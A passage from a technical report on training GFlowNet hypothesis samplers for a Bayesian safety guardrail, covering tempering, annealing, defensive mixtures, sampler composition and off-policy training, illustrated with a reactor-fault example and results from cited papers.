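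One remedy is to give no reward to hypotheses below a minimum plausibility. In the reactor example, a cut-off at one millionth of A's posterior would remove the million far-fetched hypotheses and keep E, so the square root would work as intended. But those million hypotheses might all describe the same leak in different ways. Their combined posterior of 0.001 is ten times that of E, so a cut-off applied to each hypothesis separately would remove the more probable danger. Bayesian averages over evolutionary trees face the same issue. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023) point out in *PhyloGFN* that poorer trees vastly outnumber the best ones, and can therefore contribute noticeably to the probability that two species share a particular ancestor.

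### Cooling the target during training

With annealing, the developer starts training on a flat target and gradually sharpens it. Annealing doesn't change the final target. The flat phase is meant to help the network find separate modes before it specialises.

*Temperature-Annealed Boltzmann Generators* (2025) shows why the starting temperature matters for networks that sample the shapes of molecules. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the probable shapes form widely separated modes. A network training on its own samples can settle on some of these modes and usually never finds the others. The modes are better connected at 1,200 kelvin, which corresponds to raising the 300-kelvin target distribution to the power of one quarter. The method therefore trains the network at 1,200 kelvin and then cools it to 300 in steps.

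*Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) reports experiments with a similar type of network, which always lost modes if training began too cold or without annealing, however flexible the network was. For a fixed amount of computing, there was also a best starting temperature. Above it, the temperature had to fall too quickly and the network lost modes again. Once the start was hot enough, the chance of losing modes depended almost entirely on the speed of cooling.

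These results concern numerical quantities. PhyloGFN is closer to a hypothesis sampler, because it builds explanations of evidence step by step. The evidence is the DNA of living species, and each explanation is a tree showing how they descended from common ancestors. For 27 species there are about 6 × 10³¹ possible tree shapes. The GFlowNet starts with the separate species and repeatedly joins two branches until one tree remains. Its reward is the likelihood of the DNA multiplied by a prior on branch lengths.

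Zhou and colleagues began training at a temperature of 16, which raises the reward to the power of 1/16, and repeatedly halved the temperature until it reached 1. At the starting temperature, the five original reactor hypotheses would be almost equally common, with C at 22% and E at 17%.

The researchers trained five versions of the sampler on the 27-species data, with 12.8 million examples each, to see which training methods helped. They compared the versions by estimating the logarithm of the overall probability of the DNA. On average the estimate cannot exceed the correct value, and it falls short when the sampler draws probable trees too rarely. A standard Markov chain program put the value at −7108.42.

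| Training method | Estimated log probability |
|---|---|
| Sampler's own draws only | −7307.99 |
| With some random choices | −7109.92 |
| With random choices and a replay buffer | −7109.95 |
| The same, with temperature halved in stages | −7108.98 |
| The same, with temperature lowered steadily | −7108.96 |

Random exploration made by far the largest difference. Annealing added about one unit, and the choice between stepwise and steady cooling hardly mattered. Zhou and colleagues tested annealing only together with the other two methods, so the results do not show how well it works alone.

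This measure is also insensitive to rare modes. If a sampler lost a mode with 1% of the posterior and was otherwise perfect, its estimate would fall by only about 0.01, much less than the variation between repeated estimates. Zhou and colleagues ran a better test, using trees of different quality. They generated the trees with a rival method, VBPI-GNN, replacing none, 30% or 50% of its choices with random ones to make the trees increasingly improbable. They then measured the correlation between each tree's log posterior and its log probability under each sampler. For the 27-species data, PhyloGFN's correlation was 0.994 for the best trees and 0.955 for the most random. The correlation for VBPI-GNN, which trains on a preselected set of trees, fell from 0.955 to 0.512.

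A harm-tilted sampler would need this kind of accuracy on improbable explanations, but the comparison does not show how much annealing contributed to it. The result was weaker on one of the eight datasets, where PhyloGFN's correlation for the best trees was 0.624.

To find the best explanation, Zhou and colleagues used a second version of PhyloGFN that looks for trees requiring the fewest changes in the DNA. They could not know the right final temperature in advance, so they kept cooling until at least one in a thousand sampled trees was among the best found so far. On all eight datasets, this version found the same set of best trees as PAUP*, a leading specialised program. Each set contained between one and 21 trees. A search for the cautious hypothesis could use the same stopping rule, with p × s as the score.

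Annealing can still lead to crowding. With the million far-fetched hypotheses included, only about one draw in 81,000 would come from the original five at a temperature of 16. PhyloGFN also starts training with an enormous number of poor trees to sample from, but good and poor trees can share many branches, so training on one kind can help with the other. Harm-tilted training would benefit similarly only if training on far-fetched explanations helped the network with plausible ones. A gentler schedule could keep a at 1 and raise b from 0 to 1, moving from the plain posterior to the harm-tilted target. This would avoid crowding, but E would still be rare in the early draws.

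### Networks that take the temperature as an input

A developer could also train one network, called a temperature-conditional GFlowNet, for a range of temperatures and choose the temperature when drawing samples. Each training step picks an exponent, raises the reward to that power and calculates the trajectory balance loss. The network receives the exponent as an input, and K becomes a learned function of the exponent because the total reward changes with it.

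Training the network once and sharpening each of its choices afterwards, as users of language models do when they lower the temperature, does not produce the tempered target. In the reactor example, the harm-tilted sampler first chooses between no fault, an equipment fault and a chemical fault, with probabilities of 4.8%, 41.8% and 53.4%. If we square the probabilities at every step and rescale them to add up to 1, C gets 62% of the draws, whereas squaring the product gives it 75%. The results differ because the first step squares the combined weight of B and D, while the correct calculation squares their weights separately before adding them.

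*Learning to Scale Logits for Temperature-Conditional GFlowNets* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of giving the network the exponent. The usual way feeds it into the network's layers along with the unfinished object. The paper's own method divides the scores behind each choice by a number that a small extra network learns to calculate from the exponent. This makes sharpening easy to learn, and training can still adjust the amount of sharpening for each exponent. The two methods can also be combined.

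The accuracy test used a grid with 32 positions in each of three dimensions, where the target can be calculated exactly. The conditional networks were trained on powers between 1 and 3, so powers 4 and 5 were outside that range. Each comparison network was trained on a single power. The numbers are distances between the learned and correct distributions, in units of 10⁻⁵, so lower is better.

| Network | Power 1 | Power 2 | Power 3 | Power 4 | Power 5 |
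|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each power | 3.69 | 2.48 | 5.36 | 5.37 | 5.36 |
| Exponent fed into the layers | 3.62 | 2.47 | 1.48 | 2.93 | 5.51 |
| Both methods together | 3.61 | 2.38 | 1.49 | 1.28 | 1.96 |

The separate networks did well on the flatter targets but failed from power 3 onwards, even though each was tested on the same target it had trained on. A network that also trained on flatter targets learned the sharp ones much better. On a second grid, with four dimensions and 16 positions in each, the separate networks learned power 3 but failed at power 4. So direct training on a sharp target can fail even at a modest exponent, and the exponent at which it fails depends on the problem.

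Kim and colleagues' network also found more modes than ordinary GFlowNets when generating molecules and short DNA and RNA sequences, even when the ordinary ones were trained at several different fixed powers. On a molecule task, gradually raising the exponent used for exploration found modes more efficiently than choosing exponents uniformly at random. Starting with high exponents and lowering them found modes quickly at first but slowed down later. However, a molecule had to be among the top 0.5% of samples by reward to count as a mode, so the counts do not show whether the network would find a catastrophe like E, whose product is small.

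Kim and colleagues also trained the temperature-conditional sampler on combinatorial problems, where the aim is to find one excellent solution. One task was to find the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to one another. On large networks, the best of 20 draws had an average size of 34.1 for the temperature-conditional sampler and 29.4 for the ordinary one, though the first figure varied considerably between runs. This result supports using such a sampler to look for the cautious hypothesis. They acknowledge that they have not fully explored very complex or high-dimensional tasks.

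PhyloGFN's parsimony version can also take the temperature as an input. After training at temperatures between 1 and 4, a single network also approximated the target distribution at 8, which is flatter than any it had trained on. Together with the grid results, this suggests that a conditional network can extrapolate a little in both directions.

*Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives* (2026) studies a training setting α (unrelated to the credible set's α) that affects how strongly a GFlowNet pursues high rewards while it learns. Unlike tempering, it does not change the target. In one test that built small sets of items, it increased the number of modes found with trajectory balance from 86.6 to 90. With another loss, both versions found 90 modes, but the sampler matched the target less well with the new setting, as the rank correlation used to judge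 its fit fell from 0.936 to 0.832.

Kim and Zhou and their colleagues vary one exponent on the whole reward. A harm-tilted sampler could take a and b as separate inputs, with the loss

[log K(a, b) + log F(path) − a × log(prior × likelihood) − b × log s(h) − log B(path)]²

Each training example would need little extra computation, because a program that has calculated a hypothesis's prior, likelihood and harm score can reuse them for any pair of exponents. The guardrail could then use the same network to get C with a sharp product, D with a high harm exponent, or a wider range of explanations with a slightly flatter target. But K would equal the total reward of the tempered target, so the guardrail could use K to estimate predictive harm only when both exponents are 1.

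Relative trajectory balance, which starts from a trained plain sampler, can handle the harm exponent b by multiplying log s(h) by b. The plausibility exponent a is harder to handle. Raising the plain sampler's probability for each path to the power a gives the correct target if every hypothesis has only one path. If several paths lead to the same hypothesis, their tempered probabilities do not add up to p(h)^a. With a = 0.5, an explanation that the plain sampler can build in 120 equally likely orders would get about 11 times the weight it should have.

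## Mixing the target with the plain posterior

Changing the exponents cannot help a hypothesis whose harm score is zero, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. A perfect harm-tilted sampler never draws such a hypothesis, even if the score is a mistake. Mixing avoids this by taking a share λ of the draws from the plain posterior p and the rest from the harm-tilted target q:

m(h) = λ × p(h) + (1 − λ) × q(h)

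The q part finds explanations that predict harm. The p part keeps the ordinary explanations, which the guardrail needs to estimate averages. The p part also keeps plausible explanations that the harm score wrongly rates near zero.

In the reactor example with λ at 0.5, 47% of draws are the normal reaction (A), 13% the narrowed pipes (B), 28% the impurity (C) and 12% the faulty thermometer (D). The second reaction (E) appears once in about 371 draws, compared with once in 189 under q alone and once in 10,000 under p.

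### What the mixture guarantees

Neither part of the sum can be negative, so m(h) is at least (1 − λ) × q(h). Each hypothesis therefore keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its tilted probability, which is half at λ = 0.5. E keeps only slightly more than half, because the plain posterior adds almost nothing to it.

For the same reason, m(h) is at least λ × p(h), so p(h) / m(h) never exceeds 1/λ, which is 2 at λ = 0.5. This ratio is the weight given to each draw from the mixture when estimating averages over the posterior. Under q alone, the weight is Z / s(h), which has no upper limit. A's weight is then about 19, and a hypothesis with a harm score of one in a million would have a weight of about 19,000.

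Bounded weights make the averages much steadier. Estimating the predictive harm to within a typical error of 10% takes about 300 draws from the half-and-half mixture, compared with 1,600 from q, 2,200 from p and 290 from the best possible single proposal. The chance that a batch of 20 draws contains no A falls from 38% to about three in a million.

The protection against wrong harm scores is weaker. Suppose the judge gives D a score of 0 when it should be 0.9. The mixture then draws D at half its posterior probability, or once in about 400 draws. If the judge made the same mistake about E, E would appear once in 20,000 draws. The plain part therefore draws a wrongly scored hypothesis often enough to help only if the hypothesis is fairly plausible. The guardrail must also check its draws with a slower, more careful judge, since the original judge would give D a score of 0 again.

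### Defensive mixtures

Statisticians have used this idea for decades. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, recommends adding the original distribution to any proposal that concentrates on rare events. This "defensive mixture" limits the damage from a badly chosen proposal. If the weights are normalised to add up to 1, the variance for a large number of draws is at most 1/λ times that of plain sampling, where λ is the original distribution's share of the mixture. At λ = 0.5, a poor proposal can at most double the number of draws needed.

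His first test uses a quantity that follows a standard bell curve. The task is to estimate its average, which is 0, and the probability that it exceeds 2.326, which is 1%. The proposal is the same curve shifted to centre on 2.326. The table shows typical (root-mean-square) errors with 40 draws. Each estimate is divided by the sum of the weights, as a Bayesian guardrail would have to do.

| Share of plain draws (λ) | Error in the 1% probability, percentage points | Error in the average |
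|---|---|---|
| 0 (shifted curve only) | 2.0 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 1 (plain sampling) | 1.6 | 0.16 |

Sampling from the shifted curve alone gives a larger error than plain sampling, even on the rare event it targets. Mixing in 10% plain draws cuts that error to a quarter of its size. Hesterberg generally sets λ, the share of plain draws, between 0.1 and 0.5. He prefers the higher values when the proposal is poor or when the same draws are used to estimate many quantities.

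His second test comes from an electricity company that had to decide how much oil to store for the winter. The probability of a shortage was about 0.3%. In a simplified three-month model, Hesterberg took half of the 500 draws from the original distribution and half from one tilted towards shortages. For estimating the expected cost of shortages, each draw was about as useful as 25 draws from the original distribution alone.

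He then split the tilted half into seven parts, one for each combination of months in which bad conditions could cause a shortage. This raised the figure to 175, while estimates of ordinary quantities stayed about as accurate as with plain draws. The gain supports using a separate component for each way a disaster can happen. However, Hesterberg knew the seven combinations in advance, and people running a safety check would have to find them. He also warns that a single tilted proposal can give too little probability to part of the shortage region, and that the observed weights may not show this because the draws may never land there.

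The guarantee assumes that the plain part of the mixture is exact. A learned posterior sampler may have lost a mode, and mixing it in would not protect that mode. When sampling from the original distribution is impossible, Hesterberg suggests combining several proposals so that together they leave no region badly underrepresented. *Two-Stage Importance Sampling With Mixture Proposals* (Li, Tan and Chen, 2013) later built on his method.

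### Adding a constant to the harm score

A developer can train one network on the mixture by adding a small constant ε to every harm score. The reward becomes prior × likelihood × (s + ε), which is proportional to

p × (s + ε) = ε × p + Z × q

The two parts have total weights ε and Z, so dividing by ε + Z gives the mixture m with

λ = ε / (ε + Z)

To estimate averages over the posterior, the guardrail weights each draw by 1 / (s + ε).

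The constant also keeps the logarithm of zero out of the training loss, because with ε = 0.01 the logarithm of s + ε cannot fall below −4.6. It also reduces the error from noisy scores. For the relief valve that sticks half the time, training on single simulations made the learned score about fifty times too low, but with ε = 0.01 the learned value of s + ε is about five times too low.

However, a fixed ε gives a different mixture for each action. With ε = 0.01, the plain posterior's share is 99% when Z is 0.0001, 35% for heating the reactor and 2% when Z is 0.5. The tilt therefore almost disappears for actions that look safe, where it is most useful. Suppose Z is 0.0001 and half of it comes from one hypothesis with a posterior of 0.00005 under which harm is certain. Half the draws from the harm-tilted target would be this hypothesis, but with ε = 0.01 only one in 200 would be.

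Choosing ε separately for each action solves this. For a chosen λ, ε should be Z × λ / (1 − λ), so a half-and-half mixture needs ε equal to Z. A rough estimate of Z is enough. If the estimate is ten times too low, λ becomes 9% instead of 50%, and if it is ten times too high, λ becomes 91%. A plain sampler that misses the catastrophes will underestimate Z, which makes the tilt stronger. But an estimate of zero would make ε zero, so the developer should also set a minimum value for ε.

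A large ε makes it harder to estimate the predictive harm from the trained network. In relative trajectory balance, which trains a copy of the plain sampler, K now equals ε + Z if the plain sampler is accurate. If ε is 0.01 and Z is 0.0001, a 1% error in K is about as large as Z.

### Why a geometric mixture is different

Another way to mix two distributions is to multiply powers of them and rescale the result. Since q is proportional to p × s, this gives

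p^λ × q^(1−λ) ∝ p^λ × (p × s)^(1−λ) = p × s^(1−λ)

The geometric mixture is therefore the plain posterior times a tempered harm score, with the harm exponent b equal to 1 − λ. It looks similar to the ordinary, or linear, mixture on the more common reactor hypotheses:

| Target | A | B | C | D | Draws per appearance of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mixture, λ = 0.5 | 47% | 13% | 28% | 12% | 371 |
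| Geometric mixture, λ = 0.5 | 44% | 24% | 24% | 7% | 647 |

But it has neither of the linear mixture's guarantees. E loses 71% of its tilted probability, a hypothesis with a harm score of zero still never appears, and the correction weights have no upper limit.

### One network or two samplers

A guardrail that already has a plain sampler and a tilted one can produce the linear mixture without further training. Each time, it draws from the plain sampler with probability λ and from the tilted one otherwise, and λ can change with every query. It can also take a fixed number of draws from each. In the oil problem, this made the estimate of shortage costs 1.9 times as efficient as choosing a sampler at random for each draw. Having two samplers also allows the separate estimates that Rainforth and colleagues recommend.

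The two arrangements are about equally likely to find E. A hundred draws from a perfect network trained on the mixture have a 24% chance of including it, as do 50 plain and 50 tilted draws together. A hundred tilted draws have a 41% chance. If the guardrail is only meant to find catastrophes, using plain draws makes it less effective, but they protect against other errors.

A single network takes less compute to train and less storage than two, and it has to learn only once which explanations fit the evidence. But if it loses a mode, that mode is missing from both parts of the mixture. Two networks trained separately may miss different modes, although this advantage shrinks if the tilted network started as a copy of the plain one and learned its rewards from the plain one.

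### A network that takes the mixture as an input

One network can also cover a range of mixtures. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) proposes giving a GFlowNet a set of weights as an input and training it on the matching combination of several rewards. The additive version corresponds to a linear mixture and the multiplicative version to a geometric one. Jain, Raparthy and colleagues (2022) built and tested such networks in *Multi-Objective GFlowNets* for design problems, where a drug molecule might have to bind to a protein and be easy to make. Training works as it does for temperature-conditional GFlowNets, with random weights in place of random exponents.

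For a safety check, the two rewards would be prior × likelihood and the same product times s. Weighting them equally amounts to setting ε to 1, so 98% of the draws in the reactor example would come from the plain posterior. To get an equal mixture, the developer would first have to divide the tilted reward by an estimate of Z.

Jain and colleagues knew that one reward can dominate a weighted sum, and also tried multiplying powers of the rewards. The weighted sum still worked best on both tasks used for the comparison. They suspect the alternatives gave the network a less smooth reward to learn. Drawing the training weights uniformly worked best, but skewed distributions did almost as well, so the network could handle mixtures that were rare in training.

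On a grid of 32 by 32 cells with three rewards, the network captured all the modes. Its probabilities differed from the correct ones by about 0.0001 on average, over 64 sets of weights. If this is a simple average over the 1,024 cells, the differences add up to about 0.1, so about 5% of the probability was in the wrong place. That is a good result for design work, but E has only 0.5% of the harm-tilted target, and an error of that size could leave it with no probability at all.

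The network also produced more varied molecules than the reinforcement learning methods it was compared with. On one task its diversity score was 0.75, and the best of the other methods scored 0.48. In DNA design, a method called MOReinforce did better on the standard measures of trade-offs between goals, but mostly by repeating the pattern GCGCGC. Its diversity score was 0.6, compared with 18.1 for the multi-objective network. A search used for a safety check should likewise avoid returning the same alarming explanation again and again. However, Jain and colleagues calculated these scores from the best 10 of 128 candidates, so the scores give little information about rare ones.

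*Order-Preserving GFlowNets* (2023) points out that some of the best compromises between two goals may never have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. In the reactor example, where the goals are a high p and a high p × s, B is such a compromise. It has a higher p than C and a higher p × s than A, but the most common hypothesis is always A or C, whatever the value of ε. This matters if the guardrail searches for a single best hypothesis, but a sampler still draws B in proportion to its weighted sum.

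*Goal-conditioned GFlowNets for Controllable Multi-Objective Molecular Design* (2023) instead gives the network a target region of scores. Requesting several regions in turn covers more of the possible trade-offs. A guardrail could use this to request explanations with a harm score above 0.9 at several levels of plausibility. *Global-Order GFlowNets* (2025) still lists input weights and target regions among the main ways to adapt GFlowNets to several goals.

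### Combining samplers after training

*Compositional Sculpting of Iterative Generative Processes* (Garipov, De Peuter and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine trained samplers without having planned the combination before training. The first result merges two GFlowNets into a single step-by-step sampler for their linear mixture. At each step, the merged sampler averages the two networks' probabilities for the next piece, weighting each network by how likely it is to have produced the unfinished object.

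These weights change as the hypothesis grows. In the reactor example, the plain sampler starts with a chemical fault 2.5% of the time and the tilted one 53% of the time. In a half-and-half mixture, an unfinished hypothesis that starts this way has a 96% chance of coming from the tilted sampler, so that sampler's network should get most of the weight at the next step. Weighting the two networks equally at every step would produce E once in 515 draws instead of once in 371. In larger problems, a separate classifier has to learn these weights from the samplers' draws.

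Choosing between the two samplers at random gives the same mixture with much less work. The merged version is useful because it can serve as a starting point for other combinations. Garipov and colleagues focus on two of them, the harmonic mean and the contrast:

- The harmonic mean, proportional to p × q / (p + q), favours objects that both samplers often produce.
- The contrast, proportional to q² / (p + q), favours objects that the tilted sampler produces more often than the plain one.

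Substituting p × s / Z for q gives p × s / (s + Z) for the harmonic mean and p × s² / (s + Z) for the contrast, so both multiply the plain posterior by a function of the harm score. The harmonic mean is a poor choice for the reactor, because B becomes the most common hypothesis and E appears only once in about 1,270 draws. The contrast reduces A from 4.8% to 0.3% of draws but makes E only slightly more common, at one draw in 169. The harmonic mean could be more useful for combining two samplers that favour explanations predicting different kinds of harm, since it would favour explanations that predict both.

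Another of their results shows how to tilt a plain sampler towards hypotheses that predict harm without changing the sampler itself. A classifier estimates how likely each unfinished hypothesis is to predict harm once complete, as the twist function does in twisted sequential Monte Carlo. The probability of each next step is then multiplied by the estimate after that step divided by the estimate before it. If the estimates are exact, a single draw comes from the correct target, so there is no need to build and copy a batch of hypotheses.

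Garipov and colleagues measured the error of their combinations on a 32-by-32 grid, where they could calculate the right answer. The absolute differences from it totalled between 0.071 and 0.167, meaning that about 4% to 8% of the probability was misplaced.

They also combined three molecule samplers, trained separately for binding to a protein, ease of synthesis and similarity to known drugs. Between 5% and 13% of each sampler's molecules scored high on all three properties, compared with 49% for the combination. The researchers could not check whether the combination had lost some kinds of suitable molecule. Combining samplers also can't create a hypothesis that none of them produces.

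### Choosing the reward after training

Proposition 62 of *GFlowNet Foundations* makes it possible to choose the reward after training. It starts with an outcome-conditioned GFlowNet, which receives a desired outcome y as an input and earns a reward of 1 for any object with that outcome and 0 for all others. Suppose somebody later specifies a reward r(y) for each outcome. When the unfinished object is u, the probability of adding a piece a should be

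[sum over y of r(y) × F(u | y) × P(a | u, y)] / [sum over y of r(y) × F(u | y)]

P(a | u, y) is the probability that the network would add a to u when conditioned on outcome y. F(u | y) is a learned quantity called the flow, which measures how much of the reward for y passes through u. The formula works without retraining the network because flows add up. A reward of r(y) for outcome y sends r(y) times as much flow through u as a reward of 1 would, and the total flow through u is the sum over outcomes.

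The reward must depend only on the outcome. In a safety check, the reward depends on a hypothesis's prior, likelihood and harm score. Using the whole hypothesis as the outcome meets this requirement, but the sums then run over every hypothesis at every step.

A more practical version would have the network build both a hypothesis and a predicted result, such as "rupture" or "no rupture". When the result matches the request, the training reward would be prior × likelihood × the probability of that result under the hypothesis. The flows still add up, and there are now only two outcomes. Requesting a rupture gives the harm-tilted target. Setting r to 1 + ε for a rupture and ε for no rupture gives the mixture from earlier, so the guardrail could change ε for each query. With more detailed results, such as the amount of gas released, an operator could change the definition of harm after training.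 But a new action changes what each hypothesis predicts, so the network would still need to take the action as an input and be trained on similar actions.

The proposition also requires training to completion, which Bengio and colleagues concede never happens in practice. If there are many possible outcomes, they suggest estimating the sums from a random sample of them. For a safety check, this brings back the original problem, because a random sample will often miss the rare outcome that matters.

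*Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Generative Flow Networks* (Pan, Jain and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a working method. Early in training, the network almost never produces the target outcome, so nearly all its rewards are zero. The method therefore has a second network, rewarded for novelty, build an object, and uses the resulting outcome as the target. The main network learns from this successful example, then tries to produce the same outcome itself.

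To avoid computing the large sums, Pan and colleagues train another network to estimate them for each new reward. This gives up part of the original advantage, although the outcome-conditioned network stays the same. They report that the method found modes more efficiently than competing methods on grids and produced more diverse biological sequences. They also note that training must cover every possible outcome. If the exploring network never builds an explanation that ends in a rupture, the main network gets no successful examples of one and is unlikely to produce ruptures when conditioned on them later.

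## Off-policy training: where the training examples come from

The target determines what a perfect sampler would draw, but what an imperfect one learns also depends on its training examples. Each training step corrects the network on one hypothesis and, because the parameters are shared, on similar ones. Two developers using the same harm-tilted reward and loss can get samplers that find different catastrophes if one trains only on the network's own draws and the other adds hypotheses from elsewhere.

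### What on-policy training leaves uncorrected

Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and variational inference*, worked out what trajectory balance does when a network trains only on its own draws. They proved that the average update changes the network's choices in the direction that reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is

the average, over the network's own draws, of log [F(path) / T(path)]

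F(path) is still the network's probability for a path, and T(path) is the probability a perfect sampler would give it. Whitammer and colleagues had already derived a simpler version in *Trajectory balance*, for fixed backward probabilities and a known total reward.

The forward KL divergence averages log [T(path) / F(path)] over paths drawn by a perfect sampler, so it becomes very large if the network misses a mode. In the reverse KL, a path the network almost never takes contributes almost nothing, however high its reward.

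Suppose the collapsed reactor sampler from earlier, which drew A 10%, B 40% and D 50% of the time, still starts with a chemical fault once in 100 million draws and then almost always builds C. C holds 53% of the target probability and the loss on the path to it is about 344, but the sampler draws it so rarely that it adds only 0.0000034 to the average loss over the sampler's own draws. The reverse KL for this sampler is about 0.8, and the forward KL is about 9.

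A low training loss is therefore poor evidence that the sampler has found everything. Deleu bounds how far a trained GFlowNet can be from its target distribution, but notes that the bounds are often impractical because they depend on the largest error on any path.

The proof also shows that K, the network's estimate of the total reward, does not affect the average on-policy update to the network's choices. In the earlier single update, a K that was too large pushed the probability of D in the wrong direction. Such errors cancel out over many of the network's own draws, and a good K only makes the updates less noisy.

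### The chance of never seeing a mode

HarmAug's sampler trained on 3.2 million examples. The table shows how often a mode would appear if the network had drawn all of these examples itself and the mode's probability had stayed fixed throughout training.

| Probability of the mode per draw | Average appearances in 3.2 million draws | Chance that it never appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 32 | almost zero |
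| 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 | 4% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.32 | 73% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.032 | 97% |

If half of the examples come from a replay buffer, as they did in HarmAug, only 1.6 million are fresh draws, and the chance of missing a mode with probability 10⁻⁶ rises to 20%. The sampler needs about 300 million draws to have a 95% chance of hitting a mode with probability 10⁻⁸.

In real training the probabilities change. A mode becomes more likely if it shares pieces with hypotheses that the network is learning to draw more often, and less likely if other hypotheses take probability from it. One appearance may also not be enough for the network to learn the mode, since each training step makes only a small change.

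A network that builds a hypothesis piece by piece can easily give it a probability as low as 10⁻⁸, since this takes only four choices with a probability of 1% each. Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixture of GFlowNets* that the number of draws needed to reach a mode therefore grows exponentially with the number of improbable choices on its path. Larger batches help little, because the extra draws come from the same network and mostly land on modes it has already found.

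### Why trajectory balance accepts other examples

Trajectory balance applies the same equation to a path whether it came from the network, a replay buffer or a person. The source of the examples only has to give every path some chance of appearing.

The reverse KL is an average over the network's own draws, so examples from elsewhere need importance weights. Each weight is the network's probability for the path divided by the source's. Suppose 1% of the training examples are C, and the collapsed network draws C once in 100 million. Each example of C then gets a weight of one millionth, which cancels the benefit of including it. Paths that the network often takes but the source rarely supplies get very large weights, which makes the updates noisy.

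Whitammer and colleagues compared the two approaches on a task similar to explaining evidence. The networks had to learn the posterior over causal graphs, given 100 observations. With five variables there are about 29,000 possible graphs, few enough to calculate the exact posterior. They chose the amount of data so that this posterior had many modes. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learned and exact distributions, which is 0 when the two are identical.

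| Training method | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, exploratory examples | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, own draws | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| Reverse KL, own draws | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Reverse KL, exploratory examples with importance weights | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

The two on-policy methods performed almost equally, consistent with the proof. Exploratory examples cut the error of trajectory balance by a factor of about 500 on the largest graphs, while importance weighting roughly doubled the error of the reverse KL. Trajectory balance with exploratory examples also fitted the target best in a molecule-building task.

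The variational approach is still an option despite the importance weights. *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (2024) reports that directly minimising the KL and related divergences often trains GFlowNets faster than the usual losses. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) proposes a family of losses for training on both a network's own draws and outside examples. But a network can converge quickly on the modes it has found and still miss others.

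The source of the training examples stops mattering only if the network reaches zero loss on every path. No real network does this, and a network fits best on the examples it sees most often, so the choice of source determines which hypotheses the remaining errors fall on.

### Random and flattened choices

The easiest source is a more random version of the network itself. In ε-exploration, the program makes each choice uniformly at random with a small probability ε and otherwise follows the network. This requires no example of a catastrophe to begin with. With ε at 1%, the collapsed sampler for the reactor would start with a chemical fault about once in 300 draws, which gives more than 10,000 examples in 3.2 million draws.

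Another option is to flatten the network's probabilities at each step by raising them to a power below 1 and rescaling them. Taking square roots would make chemical faults appear once in about 12,700 draws instead of once in 100 million. Unlike tempering the target, this changes only the training examples, so a fully trained network would still sample from the ordinary harm-tilted target.

Both methods work well for the reactor because its hypotheses take only two choices. If an explanation instead needed five unusual pieces and the network had 100 options each time, random choices with ε at 5% would supply all five in about three draws out of 10¹⁷. Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *Avoid What You Know*. They argue that when a network has almost collapsed onto a few modes, both its own choices and uniform random ones have a negligible probability of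 reaching the others.

Exploration can work better if the developer knows something about where the modes are. Whitammer and colleagues used a grid of 128 by 128 cells with four modes near the corners. Each path starts at one corner and moves away from it until the network ends it. They made stopping less likely early in training, so more paths reached the distant modes and trajectory balance converged much faster. A similar change would make a hypothesis sampler build longer explanations, which would help only if the explanations it misses, those that predict catastrophes, are long.

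*Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) compared several sources of training examples on harder grids. The highest rewards lie in clusters near the corners, surrounded by cells with almost no reward. The network can get stuck in a region in the middle, where the reward is moderate. The table shows the average number of high-reward cells found over five runs. The last row is for a second network, the Teacher, described below.

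| Source of training examples | 2 dimensions, side 256 (2,601 to find) | 4 dimensions, side 16 (81 to find) | 4 dimensions, side 32 (1,296 to find) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own draws only | 734 | 7 | 17 |
| With 1% random choices | 673 | 7 | 24 |
| With a bonus for novelty | 1,045 | 12 | 25 |
| With replay favouring high rewards | 2,165 | 39 | 120 |
| With replay favouring high loss | 2,055 | 16 | 47 |
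| With the Teacher | 2,453 | 51 | 247 |

Each method could calculate 96,000 rewards, or 384,000 on the last grid. The first two grids have about 65,000 cells each, so checking every cell would have found all the modes within the budget. On-policy training found 28% of them on the first grid and 8% on the second. Random choices did not help on either grid, but on a larger four-dimensional grid, with side 128, they raised the number of modes found from 229 to 867. Kim and colleagues suspect that random choices helped there because the clusters are large, so a random step inside one often lands on another high-reward cell.

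The counts don't measure how many separate clusters the Teacher reached, and a safety check needs to reach as many as possible. On the last grid in the table, the 1,296 cells form 16 clusters of 81, so the Teacher's 247 cells could in principle come from only four clusters.

### Replaying earlier finds

A replay buffer stores hypotheses for reuse, so it helps with a mode only after something else has found an example of it. A mode with probability 10⁻⁶ appears about three times in 3.2 million draws, and three small updates may have little effect. With replay, the network can train on those three examples hundreds of times. Replay also helps the network retain modes it would otherwise lose.

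Replay doesn't help the sampler learn a mode that is missing from the buffer. In the collapsed reactor sampler, the loss is already close to zero on A, B and D, so replaying them barely changes the network, and the sampler still misses C and E.

*An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of Using a Replay Buffer* (Vemgal, Lau and Precup, 2023) tested replay on a grid and a molecule-building task and reported significantly better mode discovery than with on-policy training. Kim and colleagues also found far more high-reward cells with replay, but it can make the overall fit worse. On a two-dimensional grid with side 128, replay favouring high rewards found all 676 high-reward cells, while the measured distance from the target rose from 2.20 to 4.54 (in units of 10⁻⁵). Kim and colleagues think the network underfitted the target because having to remember more modes made it harder to learn.

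The comparison also gave replay some advantages. Replay had twice as many training steps for the same number of rewards, and its buffer could hold a tenth of all the cells in the grid. Any buffer would hold a smaller share of all possible explanations, so the developer has to decide which ones to keep.

### When replay entrenches the first catastrophes

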